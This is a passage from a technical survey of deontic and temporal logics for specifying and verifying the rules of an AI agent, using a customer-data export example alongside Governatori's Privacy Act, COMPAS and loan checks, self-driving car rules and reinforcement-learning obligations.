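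A remedy inspired by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda keeps the export out of the scope of O. The rule then requires only that the data be encrypted, and encryption does not entail an unapproved export. Some logicians resolve Chisholm's paradox by letting the duty not to notify lapse once the violation is settled, at which point the duty to notify replaces it. That solution suits rule 4, because the notice comes after the export. It does not help with the encryption rule, because the agent encrypts and exports in a single act. McNamara and Prakken make the same point about the gentle murderer, who kills and kills gently in a single act.

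Suppose that rule 5 allowed the agent to export to the archive or to the auditor. Most readers would take this to permit either, a reading known as free-choice permission. In SDL, P(p ∨ q) requires only that p or q be true in some ideal world, so it is compatible with a ban on exports to the auditor. A verifier that accepts only actions it can derive permission for would therefore wrongly reject an export to the auditor. Adding an inference from P(p ∨ q) to both Pp and Pq would make everything permitted once anything is, because SDL already derives P(p ∨ q) from Pp for any q. The specifier can avoid the problem by writing Pp ∧ Pq instead.

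### Weak and strong permission

Calegari and colleagues imagine a town whose mayor has banned dogs and ruled that people may choose whether to keep cats. No rule mentions bobcats. One resident thinks he may keep his bobcat because nothing forbids it, but the mayor thinks the resident should have asked. The resident has a weak permission, which exists whenever the rules do not entail a prohibition. Cat owners have a strong permission, because the rules entail that they may keep cats.

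SDL cannot represent, within a model, the difference between permitting something and having no rule about it. Pφ is defined as ¬O¬φ, so at every world each action is either permitted or forbidden. Calegari and colleagues represent the difference with CP-nets, which are compact descriptions of what someone prefers when everything else is equal. A community that permits cats but has no rule about bobcats ranks having cats and not having them equally, but does not rank the same two options for bobcats. This approach requires restricting the language so that O and P cannot apply to a statement containing "or".

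Software engineers face the same choice when they set a default. A default-allow policy lets an action go ahead with only weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids it, while a default-deny policy requires strong permission, meaning that a rule grants it.

In SDL, rule 5 is w → Pe. Under default-allow, it doesn't change what the agent can do, because rule 2 forbids only unapproved exports. But if somebody later adds a ban on all exports, O¬e, it will conflict with rule 5 whenever the agent holds approval, and a consistency check that includes w will detect the conflict. Under default-deny, the export tool can run only because rule 5 permits it.

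The six rules also have a gap under default-deny. Rule 1 forbids the agent to read records before the customer has authenticated, but no rule permits it to read them afterwards, so a default-deny gate that applied the rules literally would block every read. If the gate accepts derived permissions as well as written ones, it would still allow the notice, because Pn follows from On in D.

### Obligation as a ranking of worlds

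Many repairs of SDL replace O with a two-place operator, where O(q|p) means that q is obligatory given p. Bengt Hansson interpreted this operator in 1969 using an ordering of worlds from better to worse, and Lennart Åqvist later built a family of systems on that idea. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) studies the weakest of these systems, E, which places no conditions on the ordering. A world is among the best p-worlds if p is true in it and in no better world. O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best p-worlds, and Oq is short for O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth.

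Four worlds are enough for the example.

| World | u | n | Position in the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | false | false | better than all the others |
| False alarm | false | true | worse than the clean run |
| Reported breach | true | true | worse than the clean run, better than the unreported breach |
| Unreported breach | true | false | worse than the clean run and the reported breach |

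The best world overall is the clean run, so O¬u is true. The clean run is also the best world without an unapproved export, so O(¬n|¬u) is true (rule 3). Among the worlds with such an export, the reported breach is best, so O(n|u) is true (rule 4). All three formulas hold throughout the model, and u is also true at the unreported breach. The four sentences are therefore consistent, and none of the rules is redundant. Ciabattoni and colleagues resolve the gentle murderer paradox with an even smaller model, in which a world without a killing is better than a world with a gentle killing.

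With this repair, the specifier loses factual detachment, so On no longer follows from O(n|u) and u. In the model above, O¬n is true even after the export, because nobody sends a notice in the clean run. A tool that guides the agent must therefore work out what is obligatory given the facts so far.

Those facts always include more than u. If the customer has authenticated, the tool needs O(n|u ∧ a). This does not follow from O(n|u), because the best worlds where both u and a hold need not be among the best u-worlds. It is often right to block this inference. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that the salt is poisoned. But Parent argues in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) that without any such strengthening, obligations would not work as cues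 for action. A specifier can fix a ranking that ignores a, but the ranking then contains decisions that nobody wrote into the rules.

The ordering also misrepresents harmless exceptions. In John Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If you never eat with your fingers in the best worlds, but always do in the best worlds where you are served asparagus, then you are not served asparagus in any of the best worlds, so you ought not to be served it. The same inference is harmless for rules 3 and 4, since an unapproved export is wrong. But for a rule that lets the agent export at night when a regulator asks, it would absurdly forbid the regulator's request. Parent avoids the inference with a second ordering of worlds, from more to less normal, and lets new information withdraw a derived obligation.

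Checking whether a formula is valid in E is no harder than in classical propositional logic. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that the problem is in co-NP and that every invalid formula has a counterexample of size polynomial in the formula's length. A designer can therefore get a small model showing why a duty does not follow.

### Carmo and Jones's two kinds of duty

José Carmo and Andrew Jones restore factual detachment by separating actual obligations from ideal ones, which SDL does not distinguish. As described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 2002 system keeps a conditional O(q|p) and derives from it an unconditional operator for each kind of obligation. It also has two kinds of necessity, one for what is fixed given what the agents have decided to do, and a stronger one for what is fixed whatever they might have decided. If p is fixed in the weaker sense and both q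 and ¬q are still possible, O(q|p) yields an actual obligation that q.

Once the agent has decided to export without approval, that decision fixes u, although the agent could have decided otherwise. Rule 4 then yields an actual obligation to notify the officer. Rules 2 and 3 yield an ideal obligation to make no unapproved export and send no notice. The two conclusions use different operators, so they do not contradict each other. Auditors also need a record of the violated duty, which remains as an unmet ideal obligation.

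The Internet Encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action. The agent cannot follow both, because it would have to send a notice and not send it. This objection is stronger against an account of English than against a specification language, because the language's designer can stipulate that the agent acts on actual obligations and that auditors check ideal ones.

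The axioms are a more serious problem. Carmo and Jones revised them several times between 1997 and 2022, and Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result from the latest version. Suppose a student can get grade A, B, C, D or F. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.

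1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C", because within that range "A or C" amounts to A.
2. Given C or D, it ought to be "A or C", because there "A or C" amounts to C.
3. An axiom merges the two cases: given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C".
4. Another axiom carries a duty over to any narrower range in which the student can still fulfil it, so the duty holds given B, C or D.
5. In that range "A or C" amounts to C. A student who misses an A ought therefore to get a C, even though a B is available.

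An agent that followed such a derivation after a breach could be obligated to choose a mediocre response when a better one was available. Kjos-Hanssen checked his results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the remaining question is whether to accept the axioms.

The strongest version of the 1997 system is even less suitable. Kjos-Hanssen proves that each of its finite models has no obligations, has only trivial ones, or forbids exactly one world. Rule 2 forbids at least two worlds, one where the breach is reported and one where it isn't, so no finite model that contains both can satisfy it.

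### Input/output logic

All the systems so far treat an obligation as a statement that is true or false at a world. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, because "do not export without approval" is an instruction. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) calls it meaningless to describe a norm as true or false. In 2000 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed input/output logic, in which a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when a holds. The pair has no truth value. The logic takes the facts as input and outputs the duties in force.

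The simplest version works in three steps, as Steen sets out in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025).

1. Take everything that follows from the facts in classical logic.
2. For each norm whose condition is among these consequences, put its second member in the output.
3. Add everything that follows from the output.

The example's three norms are (⊤, ¬u) for rule 2, (¬u, ¬n) for rule 3 and (u, n) for rule 4. If the input is u, the output contains ¬u and n. These do not contradict each other, because the fact u is not itself carried into the output. However, the result is the pragmatic oddity again, and the simple version cannot link duties in a chain. Reusable output links them by feeding the output back in as input, but the input then contains both u and ¬u, and this contradiction yields every formula.

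Makinson and van der Torre's remedy, constrained output, discards just enough norms to keep the output consistent with the facts. The table gives the results for both versions of the disputed record, using reusable output with the facts as the constraint.

| Fact | Norms kept | Duties in the output |
|---|---|---|
| ¬u (the export had approval) | all three | ¬u and ¬n |
| u (it had none) | (¬u, ¬n) and (u, n) | n |

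In the second row, the method has to drop (⊤, ¬u) because that norm's output contradicts the fact. Nothing then triggers (¬u, ¬n), so the agent's only duty is to notify the officer. If the specifier adds rule 6 as (u, ¬n), the method finds two largest consistent sets of norms, one requiring the notice and the other forbidding it, and only a priority between the rules can determine which set applies.

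The constrained output is useful for deciding what the agent should do next but poor for auditing because, as Steen notes, it omits a violated obligation that is, in principle, still in force. Parent describes the same effect in other systems and points out that compliance with an obligation is hard to check once the model no longer contains it. In this example, a second computation solves the problem. The simple, unconstrained output still contains ¬u, and comparing it with the fact u reveals the breach.

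Constrained output also assumes that the export was a violation. The export could instead have been a legitimate exception to rule 2, and *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) concludes that the logic needs a mechanism for both readings.

Constraints also make the computation harder. Without them, deciding whether a duty is in the output is coNP-complete, about as hard as checking validity in E. With them, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists believe is strictly harder. Constrained output also has no known proof theory, so a tool cannot justify its answer with a derivation in the logic.

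Steen's prototype, *rio*, reduces both kinds of output to a series of questions for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a propositional formula can be true. *rio* returns a finite list of formulas from which every duty in force follows. This suits an agent in an unfamiliar situation, which might otherwise have to guess possible duties and test each one, and could miss an important one. An earlier knowledge base, DAPRECO, encodes much of the European Union's data-protection regulation in a first-order variant of input/output logic. But *rio* handles only propositional formulas, so it cannot quantify over customers or approvals. Neither (u, n) nor O(n|u) includes the three-step deadline in rule 4, because neither notation has an operator for time.

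## Whether temporal logic can express obligations and permissions

The temporal formulas can express the deadline that the deontic notations cannot, but they represent duties and permissions poorly. Rule 2, written as G ¬u, rejects every trace with an unapproved export, whether or not the agent then notifies the officer. Rule 4 is meant to distinguish these two cases, but a verifier that requires every rule to hold rejects both. Rule 5, by contrast, excludes no trace, so no trace can show whether it is in force.

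In this section F always means "eventually", and O¬ expresses a prohibition.

### Governatori's Privacy Act

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues that such difficulties may make LTL unsuitable for checking compliance with legal norms. He starts from the premise that people can break a norm without making the system that contains it inconsistent. They can sometimes also compensate for the breach, which makes the result legally acceptable, though less desirable than compliance. He illustrates this with an invented three-section Privacy Act modelled on Australian law.

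1. Nobody may collect personal information, except under a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so section 3 still prohibits collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all said collecting the medical information was illegal.

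Let c stand for a court order, p for collecting personal information, d for destroying it unread and m for collecting medical information. A prohibition applies at every moment, so Governatori writes the ban on p as G¬p. If a permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, as in SDL, permission to do p is ¬G¬p, which is equivalent to F p.

To express compensation, he adds an operator, ⊗, because the obvious condition for "the ban is in force and somebody has broken it", G¬p ∧ p, can never be true. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds at every step, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. With this operator he writes the Act as four formulas, and the organisation's run satisfies all of them.

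| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| N1. ¬c → (¬p ⊗ d) | Without an order, collecting is forbidden, and destruction compensates for it | The destruction follows the collection |
| N2. c → F p | With an order, collecting is permitted | There is no order |
| N3. G¬p → G¬m | If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical | The organisation does collect personal information, so the left-hand side is false |
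| N4. F p → F m | If personal collection is permitted, so is medical | Both collections take place |

The formulas therefore classify an illegal run as compliant. The error comes from F p, which is meant to express a permission but is true if the organisation collects the information, legally or not. Governatori expects the same problem in any logic that counts an action as permitted if it occurs in at least one more or less legal state, because a compensated violation occurs in such a state. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in SDL.

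### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is wrong. N2 treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so it implies that anyone with a court order will at some point collect information. N3 is also wrong, because it stops restricting medical collection once somebody collects personal information. They write one LTL formula for each class of runs instead of translating each section separately. The same method works for rules 2 and 4 of the example, if we leave the other rules aside.

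| Class of run | Privacy Act | Rules 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(c ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬m)) | G ¬u |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬c ∧ p) ∧ G((¬c ∧ p) → F d) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m) | F u ∧ G(u → F≤3 n) |
| Violating | F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬F d))) | F(u ∧ ¬F≤3 n) |

Every run falls into exactly one class. The organisation's run is violating because it collects medical information without an order. For the customer-data agent, the formulas distinguish a reported breach from an unreported one, which G ¬u alone could not do.

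So LTL can distinguish legal runs from illegal ones as lawyers do. Governatori had already conceded this. His note refutes one formalisation, but he describes another that would succeed, in which someone lists all the lawful paths through a system and derives the formulas from them. He calls that approach useless because a human has then already done the legal reasoning and the check can only pass. Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act rather than from a system, so their check can fail, and it does fail on Governatori's own example.

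His complaint about the human reasoning is harder to dismiss. Section 3 makes one permission depend on another, but the LTL formulas mention only the court order. To write them, someone had to work out that an order is the only source of permission. If parliament amended section 1 to allow collection with the person's consent, section 3 would automatically allow medical collection in the same cases, but someone would have to find and edit every LTL formula that contains c. This is easy for six rules, but in a long rulebook with many exceptions the hand-written formulas could easily diverge from the text. Governatori describes normative reasoning as defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands unless there are reasons against it. But his own formula N1 has the same weakness, because he wrote the court-order exception directly into it.

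### One violation flag for each norm

A simple way to combine temporal and deontic logic starts from Anderson's 1958 version of SDL, which uses a violation flag v and defines Oφ as □(¬φ → v), where □ means "necessarily". Anderson also assumed that violations are avoidable, which gives axiom D. If Oφ and O¬φ both held, v would be true whether φ was true or false, and nobody could avoid a violation. With this definition, a verifier can use the extra propositional letter v instead of a deontic operator.

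A single flag has the weakness already noted for SDL, since it is true whether or not a breach is reported. Giving each norm its own flag fixes this. Let v2 abbreviate u, and let v4 abbreviate u ∧ ¬F≤3 n, so that v4 marks an unapproved export with no notice in time.

| Run | v2 | v4 |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved export | never true | never true |
| Unapproved export, notice two steps later | true at the export | never true |
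| Unapproved export, no notice | true at the export | true at the export |

A designer can now check G ¬v2 before deployment and separately check G ¬v4 on a model in which unapproved exports occur. The flags also avoid Ross's paradox. They belong only to written rules, so the derived duty to notify the officer or export data has no flag, and no run gets credit for fulfilling it.

The flags also reveal the conflict between rules 4 and 6, which ContrAgent's check before deployment did not detect. Let v6 be true whenever the agent notifies the officer at or after an unapproved export. Then G(u → F(v4 ∨ v6)) is true on every infinite trace, since the agent must break one rule or the other. A solver can prove this from the definitions, without a model of the agent.

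None of this makes LTL more expressive, because v2 and v4 only abbreviate existing LTL formulas. The flags record which norm the agent broke, but a person still has to decide which breaches a later action can repair.

### Deadlines

Work on duties over time distinguishes maintenance obligations, which an agent must meet at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which it must meet at least once. Rule 6 is a maintenance obligation, and rule 4 is an achievement obligation. Broersen (2006) argues that achievement obligations in general need a deadline. The monitoring verdicts for rule 4 support this claim, because no finite run could violate the rule if it had no three-step limit.

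A line of research that includes *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* by Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004) reduces deadline obligations to CTL with violation flags. The deadline can be an event instead of a number of steps. Suppose that the agent must notify the officer before the customer's session closes, and let t stand for the closing. In this style the duty becomes

¬E[¬n U (t ∧ ¬n ∧ ¬v)].

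Every possible path to the closing includes either a notice or a violation. If the agent is late, the formula makes the violation flag true at the deadline so that other rules can refer to it, but it doesn't forbid the agent from continuing. This deadline still works if a filter discards routine events, as long as the filter keeps the closing, whereas a deadline counted in steps would not.

*Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider) attaches time intervals to norms for cases where clock time matters. It also adds a "reparation" operator for what an agent must do after violating an obligation or a prohibition, and defines both when a trace satisfies a norm and when it violates one.

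### Marking forbidden transitions

Normative temporal logic puts norms in the model instead of the formula. The designer marks some transitions as forbidden, and the set of forbidden transitions is called a normative system, η. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues) replaces CTL's path quantifiers A and E with Oη and Pη. Oη means "on all paths that obey η", and Pη means "on some path that obeys η". The paper gives a sound and complete proof system for the logic and identifies four model-checking problems.

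This lets us test rule 5 with the formula Oη G(w → Pη X e), which holds if the agent can lawfully export at the next step wherever it lawfully arrives with approval. If somebody adds a ban on all exports, the marks cover the approved exports too, and the check fails at any state the agent lawfully reaches with approval. A single trace cannot reveal this, because permission depends on the lawful steps available at a state, and a trace records only the step the agent took. The formula also fails if the agent has no working export tool, so a failure does not by itself show that the rules withhold permission.

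Rule 4 causes the same problem here as in SDL. If η marks every unapproved export as forbidden, no path that obeys η contains one, so Oη G(u → φ) is vacuously true for any φ. Using a separate index for rule 4 avoids this problem, because one model can carry several normative systems. If η4 marks only the transitions that let the three-step deadline pass without a notice, unapproved exports remain on the paths that obey η4, and Oη4 G(u → Oη4 F≤3 n) is no longer vacuous. The model's states then have to count the steps since the export. If we combine η4 with marks for rule 6, a run that exports without approval can reach a state from which every transition is forbidden, which again reveals the conflict.

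Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, use a cruder version of the idea. They label an unmanned aircraft's actions on the ground as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, delete the forbidden transitions, and ask a model checker CTL questions, such as whether the aircraft can eventually take off. With up to 40 obstacles on the airfield, the model checker answered each question in less than 0.12 seconds. None of the six questions contains a deontic operator. Ghosh and Smith note that the method requires knowing only which actions are forbidden, so the labels "obligatory" and "permissible" have no effect on the result. Deleting transitions suits a controller that can physically block an action, but it is the wrong model for rule 4 because a model without violations cannot show what the agent does after one.

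### Permissions that change the duties in force

Governatori's strongest demand was that permissions should help determine which obligations apply. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) meets this demand with DeoTEL, a logic that combines LTL's operators with answer set programming, a method of computing conclusions from rules that have exceptions. DeoTEL has two negations. The formula ∼e means that there is explicit evidence against e, while "not e" means only that there is no evidence for e. The formula P e expresses a strong permission because it requires explicit evidence that e is not forbidden.

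With these tools, rules 2 and 5 become two formulas that depend on each other:

- G(not P e → O∼e): exporting is forbidden unless a rule explicitly permits it;
- G(w → P e): approval gives that permission.

Without approval, nothing supports P e, so the prohibition is in force. If someone deletes the second formula, every export is forbidden. Rule 5 now affects the result, although a run still cannot violate it.

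The same pattern handles the Privacy Act. Two formulas forbid p and m unless there is explicit permission, a third derives P p from c, and a fourth derives P m from P p. In the disputed run there is no court order, so neither P p nor P m holds. The organisation's illegal collection makes p true but provides no evidence for P p, so the prohibition on medical collection still applies and the run violates it. If parliament adds consent as a ground for permission, the specifier adds one formula deriving P p from consent, and P m follows.

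Soldà and colleagues also weaken axiom D. An obligation and a prohibition of the same action may both hold as long as the trace determines whether the action took place, because the agent has then violated one of them. At the deadline in the example, the agent is both required and forbidden to send the officer a notice. DeoTEL accepts the run and records which of the two the agent violated, but doesn't determine which should take priority.

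Soldà and colleagues spread duties over time with "repeaters", special letters that renew a duty at each step until a stopping condition is met. For a maintenance obligation, the repeater produces the duty at every step, so the duty continues after a failure and each failure counts separately. For an achievement obligation such as rule 4, it produces On only when the agent sends the notice or the deadline arrives, so the run contains exactly one fulfilment or one violation. Another rule can cancel a repeater. For example, a cancellation rule could end the duty to notify if a reliable record, found one step after the export, proved that the agent had held approval all along.

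These choices have drawbacks. To avoid Ross's paradox, DeoTEL treats O(φ ∨ ψ) as equivalent to Oφ ∨ Oψ. A specifier therefore can't require an agent to notify either the officer or her deputy and let it choose which, because one of the two notices must itself be obligatory. Deciding whether a DeoTEL specification has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be much harder than the same problem for LTL, which is PSPACE-complete. Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented the logic but planned to use an existing solver, telingo.

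They do identify a fragment that covers all their examples and that a program can translate into LTL with only a polynomial increase in size. This translation makes the earlier dispute much less important. Alechina and colleagues were right that LTL can describe the lawful runs, and in this fragment an algorithm derives the LTL formulas from the norms, so nobody has to rewrite the formulas by hand after each amendment.

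### Deontic temporal logic applied to COMPAS and loans

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) applied a combined deontic and temporal logic to two datasets of recorded decisions. One comes from COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the other contains loan decisions. Priya and Rao checked five properties for each with Z3, an SMT solver, and concluded that neither system is ethical. A revised version appeared in March 2026.

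Their logic joins SDL to LTL. A formula is true or false at a time t in a world w. The temporal operators move along the timeline of w, while Oφ is true if φ is true at time t in every ideal alternative of w. They chose linear time because it is simple and because, they argue, an AI system's obligations typically unfold along a single execution path. This choice is reasonable for decisions already made, since each record has one fixed history. Every world has an ideal alternative at every time, so axiom D holds, and the logic inherits SDL's difficulties with conflicting rules.

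Both datasets satisfied properties (a) and (e) and failed (c) and (d). The loan data also satisfied (b), which the COMPAS data failed. One can check whether O and P contributed to these results by deleting them and reading each formula with Priya and Rao's definitions of its letters. For example, "The system considers sensitive attributes" is true in the COMPAS data exactly when the defendant is African-American, and "The system performs a recidivism assessment" is true exactly when the data record that the defendant reoffended.

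| Property | Verdict | What the formula requires without O or P |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (b): assess people without using sensitive attributes | failed | Everyone who is not African-American reoffended |
| COMPAS (c): do not label people by sensitive attributes | failed | Everyone is African-American and nobody is labelled a recidivist |
| Loan (a): give every applicant a decision | satisfied | Every applicant was approved or not approved |
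| Loan (c): treat similar applicants alike | failed | Applicants with similar credit scores and incomes got the same outcome |
| Loan (e): let rejected applicants appeal | satisfied | Every rejected applicant was rejected |

Almost any dataset would fail both COMPAS properties, and every dataset would satisfy loan (a) and (e). Restoring the operators does not fix the formulas. COMPAS (c) has the form ¬P(φ → ψ), which is equivalent in SDL to O(φ ∧ ¬ψ). It was meant to forbid labelling people because of race, but it obliges the system to consider race and label nobody. Loan (a) makes a logical truth obligatory, which SDL's principle RN already guarantees.

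The operators, as the published algorithms define them, cannot have produced the failures either. The algorithms declare "permitted" and "obligatory" to Z3 as functions that take a truth value and a time and return a truth value, and they show no axioms for either. Z3 can therefore assign them any functions that satisfy the assertions. If the only assertion is that something is obligatory, Z3 can satisfy it with a function that makes everything obligatory, whatever the data contain. COMPAS (b) would therefore pass if it were checked alone in this form. The reported failure must have come from a different encoding, and the one that Priya and Rao print for this property omits O.

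The temporal operators had no effect either. Each letter's value comes from a fixed field in a person's record and never changes, so "always", "eventually" and "now" are equivalent.

Loan (c) is the only informative result in the table. Applicants with similar finances received different decisions, and ordinary first-order logic can express that without O or G. Priya and Rao interpret the result as a disparity between men and women, but the formula doesn't mention gender. They are otherwise careful about the study's scope. They say that the results concern example datasets and don't evaluate any deployed system, and that they checked recorded outcomes, not a model's inner workings.

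The right to appeal is the one property where P could have mattered, because people can hold that right without using it. In the COMPAS data, however, the propositional letter for "may appeal" is true exactly when the person's risk category is "High", and in the loan data it is true exactly when the applicant was rejected. A real test of P would need a separate record of who had a way to appeal, and axioms that connect P to that record.

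## Logics of agency: what this agent ought to bring about

The deontic operators so far attach duties to outcomes. O¬u means that there ought to be no unapproved export, but it doesn't specify who has to prevent one. That is harmless while the customer-data agent acts alone. But if a second agent can open the same files and might leak them, "It ought to be that the record stays private" can be true even if the first agent cannot keep the record private by itself. "This agent ought to keep the record private" is a different claim, and it seems unfair unless the agent can do so. The same problem arises with chance, because an agent can take every precaution and still lose the data.

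Chisholm proposed in 1964 to translate statements about what an agent may or must do into statements about what may or must be the case, so that "the agent is permitted to export" becomes "it is permitted that the agent exports". *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) reports that Horty later showed that this translation does not always work. Horty's alternative builds on STIT ("sees to it that") logic.

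### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model represents possible futures as a tree of moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices partition the histories that pass through it. By making a choice, the agent rules out the histories outside that choice. Other agents and chance determine which of the remaining histories comes about.

Choices must meet two conditions. First, two histories that share a later moment must belong to the same choice now, because an agent cannot yet decide between futures that separate only later. Second, every combination of choices, one for each agent, must contain at least one history, so no agent's choice can remove another agent's options at the same moment.

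A formula is true or false at a moment m on a history h, and "agent i sees to it that p" has this clause:

- m/h ⊨ [i] p exactly when p is true at m on every history in the choice of i that contains h.

Under this operator, named after Brian Chellas, an agent also brings about whatever was going to happen anyway. A stricter "deliberative" version adds the condition that p is false on at least one history through m.

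Suppose the customer-data agent, i, has approval for an export, so rule 2 doesn't restrict it. It can export a redacted file or the full one. At the same moment, a second agent, j, decides whether the day's files stay in the company or go to an outside contractor. Let p mean that the record stays private, and let each of the four histories have a numerical rating.

| | j keeps the files | j sends them out |
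|---|---|---|
| i exports a redacted file | private, value 10 | private, value 8 |
| i exports the full file | private, value 9 | not private, value 0 |

If i redacts the file, it sees to it that p, because p is true whatever j does. If i exports the full file and j keeps it, the record stays private, but only j has seen to that.

### The dominance ought

In Horty's theory, one choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Agent i ought to see to it that p, written Oᵢ p, if all its undominated choices guarantee p.

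In the table, redacting is better in both columns (10 against 9, and 8 against 0). It is the only undominated choice and it guarantees p, so Oᵢ p is true. The duty depends on the moment, not the history, so it also holds on the history where i exports the full file and the record leaks. The logic can therefore represent a violated duty.

Now suppose the full file would save enough work to raise its value from 9 to 12 when j keeps it. The full file is now better in the first column and worse in the second, so neither choice dominates. Since exporting the full file doesn't guarantee p, Oᵢ p is false. But the record is private in the best history, which is worth 12. If only that history counts as ideal, as SDL allows, it ought to be that the record stays private. It also ought to be that i exports the full file, which is a gamble on what j does. Horty used this kind of gamble against Chisholm's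 translation, because the dominance ought doesn't require the agent to take the gamble.

### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, combined the dominance ought with CTL*, a temporal logic that includes both LTL and CTL. They applied the combined logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), six rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. They formalised four of the rules and left out two as too vague, including "Be careful of areas with limited visibility".

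Even the plain rules required choices about how to formalize them. "Do not hit someone from behind" can mean that the car ought to ensure there is no such collision, or that it ought not to bring one about deliberately. Once a collision is inevitable, the first duty lapses, but the second remains in force and the car fulfils it trivially. Under the first version of "Right-of-way is given, not taken", a car skidding into a junction had the absurd duty to make every other car give way, because it could not avoid proceeding. The replacement has two separate duties: each car must not proceed without right of way, and all the cars as a group must give it to one of them.

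They also criticise RSS for holding a car responsible only for accidents that involve the car itself. They interpret this as permission to refrain from refraining from an accident between two others. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so on this reading RSS would allow a car to cause accidents between others. The equivalence is valid, but it doesn't fit their examples, such as a car that brakes repeatedly until a driver further back hits someone. In STIT terms, a car brings about an accident only if the accident happens whatever the other drivers do, and an alert driver might have stopped in time. The formula therefore doesn't cover a car that only makes an accident more likely.

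Their model checker takes an automaton with a weight on each transition and tests whether the agent has a given duty.

1. For each action available now, compute the highest and lowest values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard an action if another action's lowest value exceeds its highest.
3. Use nuXmv, an existing model checker, to test whether every run that begins with a remaining action satisfies the formula. The agent has the duty if they all do.

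Step 2 matches Horty's definition only if the model has one agent and treats everyone else's behaviour as chance. In the original table, redacting is worth between 8 and 10 and the full file between 0 and 9. These ranges overlap, so the checker would rule out neither action and would find no duty to keep the record private. Horty's definition yields that duty because it compares the actions one column at a time.

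Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Its designer had proved that no collisions occur if every car uses it. The checker nevertheless found that a car has a duty to avoid collisions only in the state where it stays off the highway. In any other state a reckless driver could hit it, so only the cars as a group can guarantee that no collisions occur.

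They then added a second car to the model and gave yielding a high weight, which produced a duty not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights to make not yielding optimal too, that duty disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. They stress that the checker shows whether a system has a duty, not whether the system fulfils it.

Duties in this logic can also lapse. An agent that ought to notify the officer eventually can lose that duty at the next step, even though it hasn't notified the officer yet and still can. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that such duties carry over if the agent has acted optimally so far, but rule 4 applies to an agent that has just made an unapproved export.

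### Expected value instead of dominance

With the full file worth 12, the dominance ought gives no guidance on privacy. An agent that knows how often j sends files out can get guidance by comparing expected values. If j does so half the time, redacting is worth 9 on average and exporting the full file is worth 6, so the agent ought to keep the record private. If j does so one time in ten, the values are 9.8 and 10.8, and the duty disappears. The two options are worth the same when j sends files out one time in five.

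*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) bases a logic on this comparison. The logic's models are Markov decision processes, the usual models for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. A policy determines the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Duties can include probability bounds from PCTL, such as a duty to avoid a place with probability at least 0.75.

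An action now seldom guarantees much about later steps, because the agent may choose badly later. For example, if the customer-data agent exports through a temporary folder, the export doesn't guarantee that the agent will empty the folder afterwards. So the 2024 logic adds a strategic ought, which covers whatever holds whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

1. Find an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value.
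2. Delete every transition that the policy does not use.
3. Pass what remains to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to test the PCTL formula.

The definition requires the formula to hold under every optimal policy, but if there are several, the checker uses one chosen by a tie-breaking rule, so a reported duty may depend on the tie-break. The method does scale. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, each reported obligation check took 21 to 25 seconds.

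A second algorithm modifies an optimal policy that breaks a requirement. In the main test, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and each move goes astray 30% of the time. The drone has to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75, but the policy with the highest reward hardly ever does. The most successful method adjusts the policy in small steps, which raise the probability of avoiding the playground when it is below 0.75 and raise the expected reward when it is above. This brought the probability to about 0.75 and the expected reward to almost 120, compared with 142 without the requirement. A method that always followed the average of these two directions ended with an expected reward slightly below 110.

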